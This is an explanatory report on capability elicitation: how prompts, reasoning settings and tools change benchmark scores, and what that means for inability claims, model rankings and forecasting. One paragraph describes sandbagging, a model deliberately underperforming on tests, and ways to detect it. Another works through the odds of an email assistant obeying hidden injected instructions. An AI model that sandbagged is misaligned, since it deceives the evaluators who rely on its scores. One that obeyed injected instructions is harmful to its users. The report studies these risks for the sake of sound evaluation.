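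AISI has since built harder tests, including Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure the models' capabilities, not whether the public versions would refuse such tasks.

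### Published studies seldom report their settings

Readers can judge a negative result only if they know how the researchers ran the model. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) checked how often studies report this. They found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that tested language models on tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. A language model read the papers and extracted the details.

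Among papers that tested reasoning models, only 2.2% of abstracts (23 of 1,044) and 21.2% of full texts (111 of 524) stated whether reasoning was on. Users can often switch it off, and this setting can change the result substantially.

About 72% of full texts described the prompting strategy, but only 5.6% of those that tested a model capable of using tools said whether it had access to any. Only 18.4% of full texts gave the date of the test, which readers need when the model behind a name such as "ChatGPT" keeps changing. Of 3,052 papers, 36 (1.2%) reported every setting that applied, and none of the 705 education papers or 84 law papers did so. The overall share has risen from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026.

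Small losses from several settings can add up. If nine settings each cut the score by a tenth, and their effects were independent, the model would score 39% of its best. Real settings interact, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how a study with no single serious fault could still report a score that is far too low.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general instead of the models tested. The typical paper tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. Doctors or officials can then be told that AI can't diagnose patients, when the study found only that one cheap model failed at a diagnosis task with reasoning off and no tools.

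The audit doesn't show that the papers' results are wrong, because researchers who don't mention a setting may still have chosen it well. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the experiments, and they could obtain machine-readable full text for only about a quarter of the papers. Outdated models are a problem throughout this literature, and although they had expected papers with negative conclusions to test models further behind the frontier than papers with positive ones, they found no evidence of this.

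### What evaluators ask for before they accept an inability claim

A low score is stronger evidence that a capability is absent if someone has read the failed attempts and worked out what went wrong. Some failures have easy fixes that would help on almost any task. For example, the model may have refused, used the wrong format, stopped with most of its budget unused, waited for a human who was not there, or hit a software fault. An attacker would soon get past such problems, so the evaluator should fix them and rerun the test, or count the attempt as a success.

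Other failures look more like limits of the model, such as misunderstanding a technical concept or losing track of a long task. The evaluator should try to overcome these on a separate set of practice tasks, then leave any that remain in the final test. Some cases fall in between. Checking every step, for example, may help a model avoid mistakes on one task but make it run out of tokens on another.

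Deciding which failures are easy to fix takes judgement, so it helps if outsiders can read the records. The evaluators can also state that they know of no easy way to raise the score substantially, a claim that another team can try to disprove. Poor elicitation is the likely cause when a model fails easy tasks but can do harder ones, or when a new model seems clumsier with tools than the one it replaced.

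AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist in which researchers set a baseline, run a small pilot study, look for egregious failures to fix, and record both the methods that worked and those that didn't. Recording the unsuccessful methods matters for inability claims because it shows how much of E the researchers have covered. AISI also tries to match its methods to attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. A single score can't show that a model might be safe when used by an amateur but dangerous when used by a well-funded group.

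Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* sets out when such a test can put an upper limit on what people could do with a model. The main condition is that the testers are at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. A hundred full-time specialists probably have more skill and labour than the lone attackers a developer worries about. They don't have more than everyone in the world who works on AI combined, but they can use any better method that gets published.

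The limit therefore holds only for a while, and the developer has to repeat the tests as methods improve. This works if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can add safeguards or withdraw access when a new method makes the model more dangerous. The developer can't do this for a model that people have already downloaded, so before releasing one it would have to predict later improvements and leave a large enough safety margin.

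A model might also deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*, and skilled testers are then not enough to show what it can do. Redwood Research suggests that a sudden departure from an earlier scaling trend could be a sign of sandbagging, since a smooth curve might be hard to fake. The sign is weak, because many curves are irregular without sandbagging. Developers can also fine-tune the model on similar tasks, which should remove the sandbagging if the training rewards good performance and the model sandbags on the training tasks too.

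Companies differ in how much of this they promise in their written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) rated the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria. These frameworks set out how a company will test for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. One criterion was whether the company gives reasons to believe that its elicitation is thorough enough to match that of realistic attackers. OpenAI scored 90%, Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five companies scored zero.

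Scores were lower for explaining how fine-tuning, scaffolds and other later improvements affect the results. Anthropic and Microsoft did best with 50%, and seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Seven also scored 10% or less on committing to a regular schedule of tests, which is a serious gap if a claim that a model lacks a capability can become false as methods improve. The median score over all the criteria was only 18%, so elicitation was not an unusual weakness.

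These ratings cover what companies had promised in writing by late 2025. A company may test more or less carefully than its framework requires, and it may have changed the framework since. Outside checks on the tests were rare. Anthropic scored highest on letting third parties repeat the evaluations, with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%. Such checks can make a difference. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raised concerns that materially affected the scope of Google DeepMind's argument and its usefulness for making decisions.

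## What does a fixed prompt show that the best case hides?

A fixed prompt can show how a model performs for people who make no special effort to get good results. It also takes few resources to run and keeps the method the same across models. These are good reasons not to rely on best-case scores alone, but several of them are better reasons to average over many ordinary prompts than to pick one.

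### What ordinary users get

Someone with a question about a tax form usually asks the model once and reads the answer. Even if a different wording would have produced the right answer, that doesn't help someone who can't tell that the one they got is wrong.

A model's best score can be far above its score on a typical prompt. *State of What Art?* (2024) tested 16 models on many rewordings of the same instructions. On a rhyming task, Falcon-Instruct 7B and Vicuna 13B tied for first with 74% on their best prompts, but averaged 17% and 15% across all prompts. On another task, changing a full stop to a colon raised one model's score from 4% to 65%. These are small, old models, and recent ones seem less sensitive to wording.

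For some behaviours, the worst case matters more than the average. Suppose an assistant that reads a user's email obeys instructions hidden in messages 10% of the time. Its best result in 20 attempts will almost certainly be a pass, because resisting once is enough to pass. But an attacker needs only one message to work, and the chance of that in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

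*On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) measured how models perform with the worst of several equivalent wordings of a prompt. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 9.4% with the worst wording and about 55% with the best. Selection bias accounts for part of that gap because it lowers the worst score and raises the best.

Results can also vary when the prompt stays the same. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) runs each instruction many times and reports the average score, the 90th percentile (called aptitude) and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles (called unreliability). If a model's average falls from 90% to 60%, it may have lost aptitude, become less reliable, or both. A best-case curve might not show the loss of reliability.

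However, a benchmark's fixed prompt can be unusually favourable. *State of What Art?* also tested four OpenAI models and found that the benchmark's original instructions beat the estimated average over rewordings in 72.5% of cases. For the oldest model, their average advantage was 21 points. A curve based on the original instructions would have overstated the performance a user with a different wording could expect. To measure ordinary performance, a tester needs a sample of the prompts people write.

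### Finding the best prompt takes labelled answers

A tester finds the best prompt by comparing the model's replies with known correct answers. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, pointed out that people often use far more of these answers to choose a prompt than they put in the prompt itself. A result described as learning from five examples may have depended on hundreds. (This is the same Ethan Perez who later objected to the altered prompts in Google's inverse scaling experiments.)

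One study tested how well someone could choose a prompt with only five labelled examples. Nine models, from 82 million to 175 billion parameters, had to complete factual statements such as "The birthplace of Dante was". The statements covered 41 kinds of fact, with about 12 candidate prompts for each. The study used two methods to choose a prompt. Cross-validation hides each example in turn and measures how well the model predicts it from the other four. The second method feeds the examples in one at a time and measures how well the model predicts each from the ones before it.

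Both methods chose prompts that scored 5 to 7 points below the best one on average. They closed only 20–40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3, cross-validation picked the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Choosing a prompt this way also had about a 27% chance of lowering accuracy by around 13%. Neither more computation nor up to 40 examples consistently helped, though the researchers tried these only on models with up to 6.7 billion parameters.

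This matters for scaling curves because a small model with a well-chosen prompt often beat a larger one whose prompt was selected using only five examples. If only the newer models on a curve had plenty of labelled answers, some of that advantage would look like progress. The size of the effect is uncertain because Perez and colleagues apparently chose the best prompt by its accuracy on the same 120 or so questions used to report its score. Selection bias therefore probably explains some of the 5 to 7 points.

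*True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, a 2022 reply by Schick and Schütze, showed that finding the best prompt may not be necessary. Their method fine-tunes a separate copy of a model with each prompt, has the copies label 1,000 unlabelled texts, and trains a final model on those labels. They tested it on three text-classification tasks with 23 hand-written prompts and either 10 or 100 labelled examples. The final model consistently beat even the best single prompt. Four prompts were nearly as good as 23, and adding nonsense prompts until they outnumbered the real ones hardly changed the results. But the method still needs some labelled examples, and sorting news stories by topic is far easier to check than most of the work people want from AI today.

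The argument for a fixed prompt has a limit, because a tester can't score any prompt, fixed or not, if nobody knows the right answers. The problem arises when a forecaster measures a best-prompt curve on tasks with known answers and applies it to tasks without them. The curve will then be too optimistic if the prompts don't carry over. One remedy is to include labelled answers in the budget and define the elicitation frontier as the best score anyone can reach with, say, five of them. Perez and colleagues similarly recommend counting every example that influenced the choice of prompt.

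For some tasks, a program can check the result, such as whether an attack has crashed a piece of software or whether a mathematical proof is valid. People can then search for better methods without knowing the solution. The argument is strongest for work such as long-range policy advice, where there is no such check and the outcome may take years to appear.

### Comparing models

If testers can choose a different prompt for each model, they can influence which model ranks first. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured this for embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that search programs can find texts with similar meanings. They ran six small models on 11 datasets with about 40 prompts each.

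The table gives each model's average rank over repeated resampling of the datasets and prompts. The second column uses the default prompts. In the third, the model in that row gets its best prompts while the others keep their defaults. In the last, that model still gets its best prompts, but the others get their worst.

| Model | Default prompts | Own best, others default | Own best, others worst |
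|---|---|---|---|
| KaLM | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| e5-large | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| bge-large | 4.1 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| bge-base | 5.4 | 4.4 | 1.1 |
| bge-small | 5.6 | 4.2 | 1.2 |

Any of the six models can rank first, but only if one party picks the prompts for all of them, as a company might when comparing its product with its rivals'. A developer who can tune only its own model gains at most about 1.3 places here. The paper's main text reports a larger gain for bge-large, from fifth to third, but the resampled ranks do not support it.

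Default prompts distorted the ranking too. The default prompt for the three BGE models instructed them to represent the sentence "for searching relevant passages", even when the task was to judge a tweet's sentiment. Their reported scores on that task were well below their scores with most other prompts. Across the study, though, most models' reported scores were above the median for their prompts. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen therefore recommend testing many prompts instead of standardising on one.

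A prompt may suit some models better than others, so giving every model the same one doesn't solve the problem. On 15 of the 25 tasks in *State of What Art?*, two wordings of the same instruction ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. Those were the most extreme pairs out of many, so two wordings picked at random would usually agree better.

A fixed protocol separates progress in models from progress in methods, and so does a frontier that gives every model the same methods and budget. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends always scoring every model the same way, but deciding how strictly to standardise prompts based on the purpose of the test.

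### Cost

Searching for a good prompt uses up questions as well as money. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark's questions to tune the prompt and keeping 20–30% for the final score. With 500 questions, that leaves 100 to 150 for the final score. At a true accuracy of 50%, the standard error of that score is 4 to 5 points, compared with 2.2 points for a fixed prompt tested on all 500. A forecaster may prefer the more precise fixed-prompt score, especially when successive models are only a few points apart.

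Searching for the best prompt takes many more runs than testing a fixed one. *State of What Art?* saved money by trying about 175 prompts on ten questions, the best 100 on ten more, and the best ten on the rest. With 100 questions, this takes about 3,550 replies, compared with about 17,500 for trying every prompt on every question and 100 for a single fixed prompt.

Measuring a model's average score across prompt wordings can take as little compute as testing one fixed prompt. The tester gives each question a randomly chosen wording and runs the benchmark once. *State of What Art?* estimated averages this way, with 20 repetitions to reduce the noise. A language model can write the rewordings, and removing the faulty ones by hand barely changed how the models ranked. Saving compute and effort is therefore a weak reason to use only one wording, though it is a good reason to avoid a large prompt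 search.

A fixed-prompt test is also easier to repeat, though not exactly. NAAIMES warns that companies hosting the same model may run it with different settings, and that replies can vary even when the tester turns off random sampling. Repeating a test a year later therefore requires recording much more than the prompt.

### More capable models, worse forecasts

On most of the inverse scaling tasks from 2022, written reasoning or a solved example was enough to stop performance from falling as models got larger. *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) found declines that were harder to fix. When a quantity was growing ever faster and might suddenly stop growing, more capable models made worse forecasts of its future value.

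Their main test uses games of FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled empires compete. The researchers stop a game partway through, give the model a written report of the situation, and ask it to predict quantities such as an empire's population or treasury at seven later points. Each forecast consists of five values, which are the model's estimates of the outcome's 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

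The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) measures how far the whole forecast was from the outcome:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

Here y is the outcome and F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome will be z or less. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 if z is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better, and placing probability far from the outcome raises the score a lot.

Forecasting tests for language models usually use yes-or-no questions instead, scored with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result (1 for yes, 0 for no). The Brier score and CRPS can rank the same forecasts differently. Suppose an outbreak ends with 100 cases. One model spread its forecast evenly between 50 and 250 cases, and another between 50 and 1,050. The second model has the better Brier score on whether there would be more than 75 cases, 0.0006 against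 0.016, because it gave the right answer a higher probability. But its CRPS is about ten times worse, at 286 against 29.

Merrill and colleagues compared the models' accuracy with their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 if more capable models always forecast better and −1 if they always forecast worse. Over 28 models, it was 0.67 for the nearest point in the game and −0.42 for the furthest (95% interval −0.72 to −0.02). When they turned the same kind of forecasts into answers to yes-or-no questions, the more capable models did better. Whether more capable models did better or worse therefore depended on the scoring rule, even though the prompt and the models' replies did not change.

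The falling curves also appeared outside the game. In simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then declined, the correlation was −0.62, but series that grew linearly before a similar drop showed no such fall. The correlation was −0.54 for COVID-19 cases, −0.67 for US house prices before the 2008 crash and −0.59 for hyperinflation. The researchers chose those three cases because they knew the growth had ended, so the cases aren't evidence of how often the problem occurs. The measles data are better evidence because they cover every usable season from 1928 to 1962, and the correlation was still −0.42 at 16 weeks. Influenza, which grows less explosively, showed no fall.

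More capable models set their 90th-percentile forecasts higher, in line with recent growth, but left their 10th-percentile forecasts about the same. This made their forecasts better when growth continued and much worse when it stopped.

Reasoning did not remove the problem. Among the 11 models that reasoned by default, the correlation in the game was −0.56, compared with −0.42 for all 28. These figures cover different sets of models, and the correlation for the 11 could be due to chance (p = 0.073), so they don't show that reasoning makes forecasts worse. The six models that could reason but had it switched off had an even more negative correlation, −0.79. A better test is to compare the same models with and without reasoning. Switching it on for three of the most capable models changed the long-range correlations by no more than 0.03 in the measles forecasts that were repeated.

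Changing the prompt had mixed results. A reminder that the trend might not continue helped somewhat with house prices but not with COVID-19 or hyperinflation. Telling the models what the data described raised the COVID-19 correlation from −0.49 to 0.39. That prompt gave the country and start date, so the more capable models may have remembered more about the pandemic. A vaguer prompt, which said only that the data described a communicable disease, raised the measles correlation at 20 weeks from −0.50 to −0.08.

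Telling models what the data was made no difference to their hyperinflation forecasts, although they correctly identified the crisis 46 out of 48 times when asked directly. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform could stabilise them, but it still followed the trend. Its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

These results don't establish that the elicitation frontier falls. The researchers tried only a few short additions to the prompt. They did not search for better prompts, give the models worked examples of growth that had ended, or let them run statistical software. The most capable model in the study was Claude Opus 4.6, and stronger ones have come out since, so the curve may turn upward again.

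The study does show that stronger general elicitation can make a particular behaviour worse. In a separate experiment with Llama 3.1, the usual post-training increased the error at least tenfold on 41% of the simulated epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter one. A health agency that asked the most capable model for a forecast in the ordinary way could get a worse one than an older model would have given, and a best-case curve would not show this risk.

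### Matching the curve to the purpose

*State of What Art?* proposes different scores for different uses, and NAAIMES similarly recommends average accuracy for typical performance and worst-case statistics for risk. These recommendations, together with the requirements for an inability claim, give four main cases.

| Purpose | Score to follow |
|---|---|
| Judging misuse risk or an inability claim | Best case over the methods and budget that an attacker might have |
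| Building a product around one prompt | Best prompt, scored on held-out questions |
| Predicting ordinary reliability | Average over the prompts and settings that people actually use |
| Judging robustness, for example to hidden instructions | Worst case over the inputs that someone else can control |

"Worst case" can mean the worst score or the worst outcome. The two coincide when the task is to ignore instructions hidden in an email, but when the task is to break into a network, the worst outcome for the public corresponds to the model's best score.

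For the same reason, no single reporting rule suits every test. *MEQA* (2025), a framework for rating benchmarks, gives a low mark to those that report only the best prompt's score. That makes sense for a general benchmark, but the best score is what matters when testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

*State of What Art?* also offers a combined score, which *Evalita-LLM* (2025), a set of tests in Italian, has adopted alongside the maximum and average:

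combined score = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

Falcon's rhyming scores, with a maximum of 0.74 and an average of 0.17 across prompts, give a combined score of 0.32. A model that scored 0.32 with every prompt would get the same combined score. Falcon would be much better for a developer who can choose the prompt, but a user who can't would do better on average with the other model. A forecaster who extrapolated only the combined score could not tell which kind of model to expect.
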